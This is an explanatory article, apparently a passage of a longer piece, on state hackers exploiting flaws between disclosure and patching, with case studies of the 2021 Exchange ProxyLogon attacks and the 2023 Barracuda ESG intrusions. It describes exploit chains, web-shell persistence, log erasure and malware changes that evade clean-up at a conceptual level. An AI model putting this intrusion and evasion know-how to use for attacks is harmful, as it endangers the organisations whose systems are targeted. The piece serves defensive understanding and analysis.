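# State exploitation surges between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its patching

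## How a vulnerability passes from secret to patched

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the system's owner did not allow, such as running commands on a mail server without a password. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Several governments run or sponsor groups that look for vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker (the vendor) and use them for espionage. These groups normally have reason to use an exploit sparingly, because each use could reveal the vulnerability to the vendor. The vendor can then write a fix, or patch, and the exploit stops working wherever customers install the patch.

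Investigators have reported several surges since 2021, in which exploitation rose sharply around the time a flaw became public or its fix came out. The attackers may be the group that found the flaw, other states, or criminals who learned of it later. Knowing the order in which people find out about a flaw helps to tell these attackers apart.

### The dates in the life of a flaw

In a hypothetical case, a state group finds a flaw in a VPN gateway, the machine through which staff reach an office network from outside, and uses it to break into its first victim. Three months later, an administrator at another victim notices odd traffic and hires a security firm, which works out that the intruder used an unknown vulnerability. The firm reports it privately to the vendor. While its engineers write a fix, the vendor may warn a few partners so that they can prepare. The vulnerability then becomes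 public, which is called disclosure. The vendor releases the fix afterward, and each customer has to install it.

| Day | Event | Who knows of the flaw | What "before the patch" means from this day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First attack | The attacker | Before disclosure |
| 90 | First detection by a defender | Also one victim and its investigators | Before disclosure |
| 95 | Private report | Also the vendor | Before disclosure |
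| 110 | Early warning to partners | Also some security firms or agencies | Before disclosure |
| 120 | Disclosure | Everyone | After disclosure, with no fix yet |
| 130 | Release of the fix | Everyone | After the fix, before installation |
| 160 | Installation at one victim | Everyone | No longer applies to this victim |

Attacks on days 60, 125 and 150 would all hit an unpatched machine, and a news story could describe any of them as coming "before the patch", but the victims' positions are quite different. On day 60, nobody outside the attacking group knew of the flaw. On day 125, the owner could read a warning and disconnect the machine, but had no fix to install. On day 150, the fix was available, but the owner had not applied it.

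The attacks on days 60 and 125 are zero-day attacks because users could not yet get a fix, while the attack on day 150 is an n-day attack. Companies define "zero-day" differently. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Security Update* (2022) applies it to any flaw without an official patch, whether or not anyone has attacked it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), an annual review by Google's threat intelligence group, counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed, which is the more useful definition for a study of attacks.

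People who report a vulnerability privately usually follow what Microsoft calls coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the vendor, a national response team or a private service that passes the report on, and the vendor gets the chance to offer a tested fix before anyone publishes the details. One such service is the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company TrendAI. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, TrendAI's customers may receive protection filters at the same time as the vendor receives the report. Some outsiders can therefore have clues about the flaw well before the public learns of it.

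Vendors usually fix a vulnerability before disclosing it, so the middle stage in the table is skipped. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found this order in 242 cases, 77.56 per cent of its sample, with a mean gap of about 17 days between fix and disclosure. The vendor disclosed first in only seven cases, where the fix took 40 days on average. When attacks are already under way, the vendor may have to disclose before a fix exists, and it may then publish a workaround (a change of settings that blocks the attack) until the patch is ready.

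When a vendor fixes a serious vulnerability without announcing it, customers have little reason to install the update quickly. Charrier and colleagues describe a flaw in a SonicWall remote-access appliance that the company patched silently in March 2024, without a CVE, the public identifier administrators use to track vulnerabilities. In late 2025 they collected an exploit that still relied on the flaw.

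Neither a workaround nor a patch removes an intruder who is already inside. Lin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Cutting Edge, Part 2*, an investigation by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant. The workaround they describe for VPN gateways should prevent new break-ins but does nothing to clean a hacked device. Attackers often leave behind a web shell, a small program that runs commands sent to it over the web. Keeping access in this way after a patch, restart or reset is called persistence. An attacker who expects a fix can use the time before it arrives to break into new victims' systems or to set up persistence on those already hacked.

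That remaining time is the window. It opens when the attacker can expect exposure, perhaps around day 90 in the example, and closes on different days for different victims.

### How well the dates can be known

Public records are less complete than the table suggests. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, used open machine-readable sources to try to reconstruct the timelines of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date disclosure for 98 per cent, a patch for 15.7 per cent, and the private report to the vendor for none.

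The exploitation dates also need care. Of 3,756 such dates, 2,401 were the day on which a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. Even a good date gives only the latest day on which exploitation could have begun. In a first run of the measurement, 40 per cent of the supposed exploitation dates were the dates on which someone had published exploit code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compared exploitation with patching for 455 flaws, but could not establish the order for 89 because both dates fell on the same day.

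A surge can start and peak within days, so databases of this kind cannot show whether it came before or after a warning. Reports by investigators who examined victims' machines are better evidence, but they too can give only the earliest attack the investigators found.

### Why quiet use preserves an exploit

Every break-in risks exposing the vulnerability. Suppose that each victim has a small probability *p* of detecting the attack and tracing it to the flaw, independently of the others. The probability that the flaw is still secret after *n* victims is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 per cent, an invented figure, this probability is about 90 per cent after ten victims, about 37 per cent after a hundred, and below 0.01 per cent after a thousand. Once one victim has traced an attack to the flaw, the vendor's fix goes to all customers, including those who noticed nothing.

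Real victims are not independent, which can make discovery slower or faster. A careful attacker can keep *p* low by picking organisations that monitor their systems badly. But a security firm that recognises one break-in can search for the same traces at all its other clients, so a single detection may expose dozens of intrusions in a week.

Mass exploitation is also easier for outsiders to detect than targeted exploitation. Typically, a program automatically tries the exploit on every reachable address, including some that belong to honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to record attacks. An exploit aimed at ten chosen ministries will probably never reach one. Using an exploit in a way that is expected to reveal it is called burning it. Older measurements fit this pattern. A 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, found that zero-day attacks lasted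 312 days on average before disclosure, and that the volume of attacks then rose by up to five orders of magnitude.

Even a secret exploit has a limited useful life, because another researcher may find the same mistake or the vendor may rewrite the code for unrelated reasons. Any state holding an unused exploit takes this into account when deciding when to use it.

### How an attacker might learn that exposure is near

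A group can deliberately speed up ahead of a fix only if it knows or guesses that the fix is coming. It could find out or guess in several ways, listed below, but none is an established explanation of a surge.

The simplest sign that a vendor will soon hear of a vulnerability is that a victim has detected the intrusion. Intruders can infer this when their web shell stops responding or when they see investigators copying files from the hacked machine. Noticing these signs requires no spying on the vendor, and every group with active intrusions can do it.

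A private report could also leak. The finder, the vendor's staff and sometimes partners see it, and any of them may be careless, disloyal or hacked. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign that targeted source code and internal development documents at technology companies. They suggest that the thieves could use such material to find new vulnerabilities. Intruders with such access might also be able to read incoming vulnerability reports, though Charrier and colleagues do not claim that this happened.

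With open-source software, the fix may be visible before users can install it. Developers publish the corrected code first and release the finished product later. The time between the two is called the patch gap. Anyone who follows the code can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a record whose "patch" was a code change not yet in any release, so no user could install it.

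Finally, a vendor may give advance notice by announcing that an important update is coming or by sending partners the means to detect an attack. A hostile group that is among the recipients, or has hacked one, would learn that somebody has found a flaw in a certain product. If the group already holds an exploit for that product, it can guess that the flaw is the one it exploits and that a patch is coming.

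### Why edge devices recur

Many of the products in these episodes are edge devices, such as VPN gateways and mail filters, which sit between the internet and an internal network. They must accept connections from unknown computers, so an attacker can reach them directly without having to trick an employee into opening a file.

Edge devices are also poorly monitored. On ordinary office computers, companies install endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which records what programs do and raises an alarm at suspicious behaviour. Most edge devices run no such software, and Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 edge-device zero-days for 2025 is probably too low for that reason. TrendAI adds that the devices keep few logs and that organisations put off patching them because it means downtime. TrendAI sells security products and so has an interest in the problem, but its account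 of the poor monitoring matches Google's.

Lin and colleagues report that on some VPN gateways the intruders erased logs, removed their own files and restored the device to a clean state. The vendor's integrity checker compares the files currently on the device with a list of the expected ones, so it may find nothing once the intruder has cleaned up. Investigators are therefore likely to first detect exploitation late, and so to date the first attack too late.

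Attackers who control a VPN gateway can also steal the passwords that staff type into its login page. Lin and colleagues found that attackers had added a few lines of code to some login pages to send every username and password to their own server. Intruders also altered a program on the gateway so that it displayed configuration fields it normally hides, then copied the configuration. They can use stolen passwords to get into the rest of the network. According to an account reproduced in Malpedia, a reference catalogue of malware, the US security firm Volexity watched one intruder start from a VPN gateway and move "from system to system using compromised credentials". Stolen passwords still work after the gateway is patched, so the owner has to reset them.

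Governments have started to treat edge devices themselves as the problem. In early 2026, US officials ordered federal civilian agencies to remove some of these devices from their networks, according to The Record.

### Group names and degrees of attribution

The intruder that Volexity watched has at least two names in common use. Volexity called it UTA0178, and Mandiant called it UNC5221. MITRE ATT&CK, a public reference work on hacking techniques, lists the two names together in its entry *Cutting Edge*.

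Each security firm sees only its own customers' machines. It collects intrusions that share tools, servers or habits into a cluster, and two firms with different customers may group intrusions differently. Mandiant reads other firms' research but bases its attribution on its own analysis and data. The "UNC" in its names stands for "uncategorized", a label that lets it report on a cluster before it is sure what the cluster belongs to. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, similarly distinguishes between activity clusters, temporary groups and formally named actors.

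Two names therefore do not always refer to the same group. Some writers equate UNC5221 with Silk Typhoon, but Google Threat Intelligence Group does not currently consider them the same. In June 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it and Microsoft would map their names onto each other's. The mapping helps readers translate between the two companies' names, but Microsoft said the aim was not to create a single naming standard.

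Linking a cluster to a country is a separate judgement, and firms reached it at different speeds in this case. Volexity had, in words that iTnews' *Ivanti patches two exploited zero-day bugs* quotes, "reason to believe" that UTA0178 was a Chinese state-level actor. In mid-January 2024 The Hacker News (2024) still reported that nobody had tied UNC5221 to a known group or a particular country. By 31 January Lin and colleagues judged "with moderate confidence" that UNC5221 was a China-nexus espionage actor. They gave these grounds:

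- the victims were in sectors of strategic interest to China;
- tools and servers overlapped with earlier intrusions by suspected China-based groups;
- some of the tools contained code from Chinese-language repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code;
- the methods resembled those of earlier suspected Chinese attacks on edge devices.

Public code is weak evidence of origin because anyone can copy it, whatever language its authors write in. The comparison with earlier intrusions is stronger evidence, but it depends on attributions that were themselves only "suspected". Together these grounds make a Chinese link likely, but they do not identify a ministry, a unit or an order. "Suspected China-nexus" means only that analysts think the group is connected with China and have not proved it. Mandiant was still using the phrase a year later. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*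 (2026) went further and called UNC5221 "China-sponsored", though only in passing.

"Suspected" also has another meaning that is easily confused with this one. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*, a guide to the company's labels, uses the word for high or moderate confidence that some activity belongs to a named group. A firm can be sure that one group carried out two break-ins but unsure which country the group works for.

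### Who surged, when, and what rose

The first step in studying each episode is to establish who was behind the rise. Once a flaw is public, many attackers can arrive at once, and their activity mixes with that of the original group. Lin and colleagues decided not to attribute every version of the password-stealing code they found to UNC5221, because too many versions were in circulation. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) describes a helpful practice in which the firm files different attackers' campaigns against the same flaw separately, under one "global event".

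Several groups may also share an exploit. Charrier and colleagues see a growing number of Chinese-linked clusters attacking a flaw around the time it is disclosed, and infer that the groups have become quicker at developing exploits and passing them to each other. But the pattern could look much the same if the groups had each worked out the flaw on their own, from the published details or the patch.

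A surge in attacks has to be dated relative to disclosure, the release of the fix and its installation, for the reasons in the table above. It also matters whether the patch prompted the surge or the surge prompted the patch. A rise in attacks shortly before a patch may mean that the attackers knew the patch was coming. It may equally mean that they grew careless or greedy for some other reason, defenders noticed the rise, and the vendor hurried out a fix in response. Only evidence of what the attackers could have known, and on which day, can distinguish between these explanations.

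A surge in exploitation may mean that attackers are hacking more organisations, or that they are working harder to keep access to those they have already hacked. A count of newly hacked organisations would miss the second kind of surge. It can also be misleading about the first, because defenders start looking thoroughly only after disclosure, and some of the "new" victims they find will have been hacked months before.

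## Microsoft Exchange, 2021: mass hacking that began days before the patch

Microsoft Exchange Server handles email for organisations that run their own mail servers. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released fixes for four vulnerabilities in it and announced that a group it named Hafnium had been exploiting them. Microsoft said Hafnium was state-sponsored and based in China, and described the attacks as limited and targeted. Three days later KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that at least 30,000 organisations in the United States had backdoors on their servers. The attacks had begun to increase around 26 February, before the flaws were made public.

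### How the ProxyLogon chain works

The front part of an Exchange server accepts connections from the internet and passes them to services behind it. The first vulnerability, CVE-2021-26855, is a server-side request forgery. The attacker sends a specially written web request that makes the front part send a second request, of the attacker's choosing, to one of the inner services. Because the inner services trust requests from the front part, the attacker can act as the administrator without a password.

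The second vulnerability, CVE-2021-27065, lets an administrator write a file anywhere on the server. The attacker uses it to save a web shell in a web-accessible folder, then reaches the shell by visiting the file's address.

A researcher known as Orange Tsai, at the Taiwanese security company DEVCORE, found both flaws. He called the first ProxyLogon, and many people now use that name for the whole chain. According to DEVCORE's *ProxyLogon* (2021), the exploit needs only port 443, the ordinary port for encrypted web traffic. It relies on logic errors rather than memory corruption, so it works reliably and is easy to reproduce. The other two flaws Microsoft fixed were another file-write flaw and one that let an attacker run commands with the highest system privileges.

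### From the first attacks to the patch

DEVCORE began examining Exchange in October 2020, found the first flaw on 10 December and had a working exploit on 31 December. It sent Microsoft a private report, with the exploit attached, on 5 January 2021.

Attacks had started by then. Volexity noticed large amounts of data leaving two customers' Exchange servers. Its report *Operation Exchange Marauder* (2021) first dated the attacks to 6 January, and an update six days after publication moved the date to 3 January. Volexity analyst Matthew Meltzer said in TechTarget's *Timeline of Microsoft Exchange Server attacks raises questions* that the early attackers chose their targets carefully and mainly wanted the email of particular people.

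Two other firms saw similar activity that month. Dubex, a Danish company, found an attack on a client on 18 January and reported it to Microsoft on 27 January. Volexity reported to Microsoft on 2 February, and Microsoft later credited both firms with reporting parts of the attack chain. *Detection and Response to Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Bromiley, DiGiamo and colleagues, 2021) described web shells that Mandiant found at one or more clients from January onward. Three firms with different customers had each come across only a few victims, which fits Microsoft's description of a limited campaign.

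On 18 February Microsoft told DEVCORE it would release the patch on 9 March, its regular monthly patch day. On 27 February the company said the patch was nearly ready. DEVCORE's dates appear to follow Taiwan time, so Microsoft may have sent the second message on 26 February, US time.

According to KrebsOnSecurity, targeted attacks gave way to a worldwide scan on 26 and 27 February. On 27 February, the security company Rapid7 detected a marked increase in attacks that installed China Chopper, a web shell in circulation since at least 2010. Microsoft released the patch on 2 March, a week earlier than planned. TechTarget reported that Microsoft moved the date up because reports of exploitation were surging.

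The attackers may still have been working against a deadline, but they would have known of a different one. Winterford (2021), in *Srsly Risky Biz*, wrote that it looked as though somebody knew an out-of-cycle patch was imminent. But as far as DEVCORE had heard, Microsoft was still planning an ordinary release on 9 March. An attacker with inside knowledge on 27 February would probably have expected about ten more days.

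Investigators disagree about how many organisations the attackers hacked before the patch. KrebsOnSecurity reported that they were rapidly installing backdoors from 26 or 27 February. But according to SC Media's *As Hafnium timeline crystalizes, signs of new Microsoft Exchange Server attacks emerge*, Tyler Hudak of the security firm TrustedSec found that the attackers scanned many servers on 27 and 28 February but left web shells on only a few. On 2 and 3 March they apparently used a script to return to the vulnerable addresses and install shells in bulk. SC Media could not establish whether the script started before or after Microsoft's announcement.

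If Hudak is right, much of the activity before the patch was a search for targets, and the number of victims rose fastest around its release. Many of the shells he examined had never been used. The attackers seem to have been collecting access to use later, including on servers whose owners were about to patch.

### Which groups attacked before the patch

The best evidence on who took part comes from ESET, a Slovak company whose antivirus products report detections back to it. By 10 March 2021 it had found web shells associated with these exploits on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries. To identify the attackers, its researchers looked at servers where the shell was in the configuration files of the Offline Address Book, an Exchange feature that the exploit misuses. They compared the malware found on them afterwards with the known tools of particular groups, and identified more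 than ten groups or clusters.

| Group or cluster | First seen by ESET | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Tick | 28 February | An IT services company in East Asia |
| LuckyMouse | 1 March | A government body in the Middle East |
| Calypso | 1 March | Government bodies in the Middle East and South America, with others later |
| Websiic (unattributed) | 1 March | Seven victims: companies in Asia and a government body in Eastern Europe |
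| Winnti Group | 2 March, hours before the patch | Two companies in East Asia |
| Tonto Team | 3 March | Two companies in Eastern Europe |
| ShadowPad users (unattributed) | 3 March | Companies in East Asia and the Middle East |
| "Opera" cluster (unattributed) | 3 March, hours after the patch | About 650 servers, mostly in the United States and Europe |
| Installers of IIS backdoors (unattributed) | 3 March | Four servers in Asia and South America |
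| Mikroceen | 4 March | A utility company in Central Asia |
| DLTMiner | 5 March | Servers that others had already attacked |

The first five groups probably had the exploit while it was still a zero-day. They could not have worked it out from Microsoft's patch, which had not yet been released. However, ESET describes only about a dozen victims of these five groups before the patch. Its findings show that several groups had the exploit by 2 March, but not that those groups carried out mass hacking before then.

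ESET sees only servers that run its products, and its researchers warned that some groups may have taken over web shells left by others, which would not have required the exploit. Matthieu Faou, an ESET researcher, told TechTarget that the company had seen nothing before 28 February, so its data missed the January attacks. Some of the groups in the table may also have started before ESET could detect them.

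Whoever installs a China Chopper web shell gives it a password, and the shell runs only commands that include it. Unit 42 found six different passwords and clusters of activity in shells from the days just before the patch. Since an automated attack usually installs the same shell everywhere, this suggests that several operators were at work. There were not necessarily six groups, because one team can use several passwords, and two teams that copy the same exploit may both keep its original password.

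On 28 February one of the passwords was "orange", which Unit 42 suggested might refer to Orange Tsai. He later confirmed that the web shell in DEVCORE's proof of concept, the sample exploit it had sent to Microsoft, used the same password.

Whoever put "orange" into an Exchange web shell on 28 February very likely had Orange Tsai's code, or at least knew what he had found. A stranger could in principle have chosen the word as a joke or a tribute, because Tsai had announced on Twitter on 5 January that he had reported what was probably his most serious flaw yet. But he had not named the product, and on 2 March he joked that nobody had guessed Exchange.

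### The wave after 2 March

Once the patch was out, other attackers could work out the flaws from it. ESET saw the "Opera" cluster start at 04:23 UTC on 3 March, a few hours after the release, but could not tell whether these attackers had developed an exploit from the patch that quickly or already had one. According to KrebsOnSecurity, tens of thousands of servers had been hacked by the end of that day, and thousands more were being hacked every hour.

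At first, spies did most of this hacking. All the groups that ESET identified were interested in espionage except DLTMiner, which uses hacked machines to mine cryptocurrency. ESET first saw it on 5 March, and it may have been using other groups' web shells. The attacks became easier for criminals once exploit code was public. *Examining Exchange Exploitation and its Lessons for Defenders* (2021), from DomainTools, a company that tracks internet infrastructure, dates the first public examples to 9 March. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed one of them, but ReliaQuest reported that a second needed only minor changes to work.

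On 12 March, Microsoft warned that attackers were trying to install ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. It counted 82,000 exposed servers still without the patch, down from 100,000 three days earlier. At the end of the month, hundreds of web shells remained on US servers, and in April the Justice Department announced that a court had authorised an operation to clean up hundreds of machines.

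The well-known victim totals combine all of this. When a reader asked about the figure of 30,000, Krebs replied that such numbers are inexact because they come from adding up what large internet and hosting companies see. The totals can't be used to work out how many organisations were hacked before 2 March. The explanations below concern only the rise before the patch.

### Did the private report leak?

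On 4 March DEVCORE concluded that the exploit used in the attacks was the one it had reported to Microsoft. That conclusion and the "orange" password are strong evidence that someone outside the disclosure process had obtained a copy. The copy could have come from DEVCORE, Microsoft or a company Microsoft had shared it with.

DEVCORE searched its employees' computers and its internal systems between 3 and 5 March and found no sign of a break-in. But it was investigating itself, and such a short search could miss a careful intruder. A Microsoft spokesperson told TechTarget that the company had "seen no indications of a leak from Microsoft" but was still looking into the cause of the spike.

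Much of the suspicion fell on the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft gives selected security companies technical information about vulnerabilities before it releases the patches. The companies use this information to write detection rules, so that their products can protect customers who have not yet patched. A sample exploit helps them test these rules, but it also gives anyone who steals it most of what they need for an attack.

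Microsoft sent MAPP members proof-of-concept code for the Exchange flaws on 23 February, two weeks before the planned patch, according to *China's Covert Capabilities*, a study by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS. The worldwide scan began three or four days after Microsoft sent the code, and ESET saw Tick use the exploit on the fifth day. By 12 March the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times were reporting that Microsoft was investigating how DEVCORE's exploit had got out, and ReliaQuest described an inquiry into what Microsoft had given its security partners.

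The timing fits a leak from a MAPP member or from within Microsoft, where staff were finishing the patch that same week. SentinelLABS does not specify whether MAPP members received DEVCORE's original web shell, with its "orange" password, or test code that Microsoft had written itself. If they received the original, any of them could have been the source; if they received Microsoft's code, the leak probably happened at an earlier stage.

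Microsoft is not known to have published a conclusion or named a company responsible. After the US brought charges in July 2025, SentinelLABS wrote that it was still unclear how the exploit had spread before the patch. Microsoft faced the same question about MAPP in 2025, when attackers exploited SharePoint flaws around the time of a patch.

A leak in late February cannot explain the attacks in January, the first of which came two days before DEVCORE's private report. DEVCORE (2021) later compared the two sets of attacks, using what other firms had published. The January attackers used the same request forgery, but then used Exchange Web Services, an interface that lets programs read mailboxes, and two flaws that DEVCORE did not know about. DEVCORE concluded that two parties had found the first flaw independently, which researchers call a bug collision. DEVCORE had an interest in this conclusion,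 which implies that spies did not steal its research, but the difference in method is evidence for it.

The main alternative is that the attackers stole the flaw earlier. SentinelLABS mentions theories that Chinese intelligence hacked Orange Tsai's devices or had access to incoming reports at Microsoft. A thief could have taken the first flaw and built a different attack around it. According to DomainTools, however, several sources reported possible exploitation in November 2020. If that is correct, the attackers had the flaw before DEVCORE found it on 10 December and cannot have stolen it from DEVCORE.

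### Did Chinese groups share the exploit?

Five clusters began using the same unpublished exploit within three days. They probably had a common source, since it is hard to believe that they all discovered it separately. DomainTools points out that researchers had previously linked several of the groups on ESET's list to the Chinese state.

These groups were already sharing tools. ESET notes that only the Winnti Group used the ShadowPad backdoor until the end of 2019, after which at least five other groups obtained it, including Tick and Tonto Team. An exploit could have spread in the same way. Vumetric's *ProxyLogon PoC Exploit Released; Likely to Fuel More Disruptive Cyber Attacks* (2021) reports speculation that the groups had shared or sold the exploit among themselves, or had all bought it from one seller.

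ESET could not establish how the exploit had spread. The code could have been both leaked and shared, since whoever first obtained it from DEVCORE's work could have passed it on. A leak followed by sharing would explain both the "orange" password and the sudden arrival of several groups. Sharing of Hafnium's January exploit alone would not explain the password.

### Did Hafnium burn its own exploit?

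The remaining explanation is that Hafnium learned or guessed that its exploit would soon be worthless, so it used it on as many servers as possible. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, proposed this soon after the patch. Jacob Herbst, Dubex's chief technology officer, told TechTarget that the attackers may have wanted to hide their real targets among thousands of others, or to get into organisations before they patched.

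Hudak's evidence is compatible with this. He attributed both the scan and the later script to Hafnium, and thought the repeated visits explained why some servers had several copies of the same web shell. But several groups using the same exploit could have left the same traces. In the first days after the announcement, people tended to attribute any attack on Exchange to Hafnium, and China Chopper is too widely available to identify who used it.

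Meltzer thought different attackers might well have been behind the mass exploitation. SentinelLABS goes further, saying Hafnium is "often wrongly blamed" for what less capable groups did. But SentinelLABS offers no new forensic evidence about who ran the scans of 27 and 28 February, so neither account settles the question.

If Hafnium did speed up, the immediate reason was probably not that a victim had detected it. Dubex stopped the attack on its client soon after 18 January, and the intruders presumably noticed that they had lost access, but no surge followed for more than five weeks. News that a patch was nearly ready would explain the timing better, but nobody has shown that Hafnium had such news.

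### What the US charges add

US prosecutors have since accused two Chinese men of taking part in the Hafnium campaign. A grand jury returned the sealed indictment, *United States of America v. Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu* (2023), in November 2023, and the US Department of Justice made it public in July 2025. Prosecutors describe Xu as a general manager at Shanghai Powerock Network, a private company. SentinelLABS identifies Zhang's employer as another company, Shanghai Firetech. Officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, a regional arm of China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, allegedly directed both men's work.

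If the charges are accurate, a state agency directed the quiet phase through contractors. Prosecutors date the first exploitation of Exchange to "late 2020", which is earlier than Volexity's first sighting but too vague to show whether it came before DEVCORE's discovery. The alleged targets are consistent with espionage. They included a university in Texas and an international law firm, where the hackers allegedly searched mailboxes for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS", the ministry's initials.

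The US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that Xu told Zhang around 30 January 2021 that he had hacked the university. Around 28 February, Xu allegedly reported his successes to an officer of the bureau, who told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. ESET first saw Tick on 28 February, the same day Unit 42 saw the "orange" password.

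The list suggests that the bureau was collecting results from more than one operator during the surge. This is evidence of shared access to hacked machines rather than of a shared exploit. The department does not allege in its announcements that the bureau ordered the mass scan, knew when the patch would come or gave the exploit to other groups.

In the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*, an FBI official says the campaign targeted more than 60,000 US organisations and successfully hacked over 12,700. These figures do not separate victims before the patch from those after it. The department maintains that the web shells were specific to Hafnium at the time. A customised version of a common shell could be specific to one group, and such shells could be used to work out how much of the surge was Hafnium's own.

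Italian police arrested Xu in Milan on 3 July 2025, and Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026. Cluley (2026) reported in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* that Xu pleaded not guilty in Houston and maintains that the Italian police detained the wrong man. A jury trial was scheduled for 6 July 2026, according to court papers cited in RIA Novosti's *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026). Zhang was still at large when Xu was extradited.

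## Barracuda email gateways, 2023: a surge to keep access, not to gain victims

Barracuda Networks, a US security company, sells the Email Security Gateway (ESG), an appliance that checks an organisation's incoming email for spam and malware. In May 2023 Barracuda discovered that hackers had been breaking into these appliances for seven months. As with Exchange, activity rose sharply around the time of the patch, but this time the attackers were trying to stay inside appliances they had already hacked rather than collect new servers, as the Exchange attackers had.

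### How an email attachment ran commands

The vulnerability, CVE-2023-2868, was in the code that screens attachments. When a message carried a TAR file (an archive that bundles several files), the gateway ran an operating-system command to extract its contents. It copied the names of the archived files into that command without checking them.

*Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes how the attackers used this mistake. They gave the first file in the archive a name that began with a quotation mark and a backtick. The quotation mark ended the gateway's own quotation. The shell, the program that carries out commands, treats text between backticks as a command, so the gateway executed part of the file name. That command opened an encrypted connection to the attackers' server,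 through which they could control the appliance. Each archive that Mandiant recovered held five files, but only the first file's name mattered, and the contents were random text.

According to the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023), the gateway only had to receive the email, and no employee had to open anything. The emails looked like clumsy spam, with poor grammar and sometimes placeholder text. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers did this on purpose, so that spam filters would catch the messages or analysts would not investigate them. Spam filtering did not hinder the attack, since nobody needed to read the messages.

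### Seven months of spying

Barracuda hired Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant named the attackers UNC4841. Larsen and colleagues have high confidence that the group spied in support of China, but they could not match it to a group they already knew. Some of its servers overlapped with those of other suspected Chinese operations. The researchers attributed this overlap to a shared supplier.

The choice of targets also pointed to China. On a few appliances, the attackers left scripts that searched stored mail for particular people and organisations, including academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong and foreign ministries in Southeast Asia. The attackers also looked for the accounts of officials from a government that was taking part in high-level diplomatic meetings at the time.

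The first known attack emails date from 10 October 2022, and the earliest hacked appliances appear to have been in mainland China. Exploitation then rose sharply in early November, according to The Record's *Chinese hackers accused of using Barracuda bug against federal, local US agencies*. Attackers compromised the gateways of most affected local governments between October and December. Some of these governments served fewer than 10,000 people. Activity dropped between 20 and 22 January 2023, around the Chinese New Year.

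The November rise was therefore a rise in victims, but it came six months before Barracuda noticed anything. Nothing suggests that UNC4841 expected exposure then, so the rise falls outside the window.

The group eventually hacked about 5 per cent of all ESG appliances, according to Mandiant findings reported in SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*. Almost a third of the affected organisations that Mandiant identified were government agencies. Email filters rarely support EDR monitoring software, as Mandiant's *Chinese Espionage Operations Targeting The Visibility Gap* (2024) notes, and this probably helped the group go unnoticed.

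### The first surge: changing the malware

Larsen and colleagues date Barracuda's discovery to 19 May 2023, while SecurityWeek's *Barracuda Zero-Day Attacks Attributed to Chinese Cyberespionage Group* gives 18 May. The company patched the flaw on 20 May and began sending scripts to clean hacked appliances the next day, and the attackers responded at each stage.

| Date in 2023 | Barracuda | UNC4841 |
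|---|---|---|
| 18 or 19 May | Discovers the attacks | |
| 20 May | Patches the flaw | |
| 21 May | Starts sending clean-up scripts | Starts changing its malware on 21 or 22 May |
| 23 May | Tells the public | Works intensively on victims in at least 16 countries from 22 to 24 May |
| 30 May | | First known use of the DEPTHCHARGE backdoor |
| 31 May | Advises customers to replace hacked appliances | Deploys DEPTHCHARGE faster after this advice |
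| 6 June | Repeats the advice more urgently | Most intense activity of the campaign, in early June |

Barracuda's clean-up most likely prompted the attackers to change their malware. They began the changes before the public notice of 23 May, so the notice cannot have been the cause. They controlled the machines that received Barracuda's clean-up scripts, so they could see that they had been discovered. They did not need a leaked report or early warning of the kind that investigators suspected in the Exchange case.

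Until then the group had mainly relied on the SEASPY backdoor, which monitored the ports that carry email and activated when it received a specially crafted packet. The attackers had installed it as BarracudaMailService, but they now gave it new names such as "resize2fstab", compressed it, and removed labels in the code that help analysts understand a program. Between 22 and 24 May they changed seven components of SEASPY and at least two of SALTWATER, a second backdoor that ran inside the gateway's mail software.

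Larsen and colleagues called this activity "high frequency operations". Mandiant told Uren (2023) that the operations were all about "digging in", as he reported in *China's Barracuda Hacks Were Just Plain Rude*. The phrase could easily suggest a rush of new break-ins, and Uren wrote that he had read it that way before he asked Mandiant.

### The second surge: malware for chosen victims

A second surge followed in early June. Mandiant called it the most intense UNC4841 activity of the campaign in a follow-up report on 29 August 2023. The attackers installed three new kinds of malware on appliances they had already hacked.

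SKIPJACK was a few lines of code that the attackers added to the gateway's own module for reading the headers of incoming mail. If a header called Content-ID held suitably encoded text, SKIPJACK decrypted it and ran it as a command, so the attackers could control the appliance by sending it an email. Duo, a security company, reported that a separate script checked for the added code and restored it if it was missing. A clean-up that repaired the module but left the script in place would therefore have failed.

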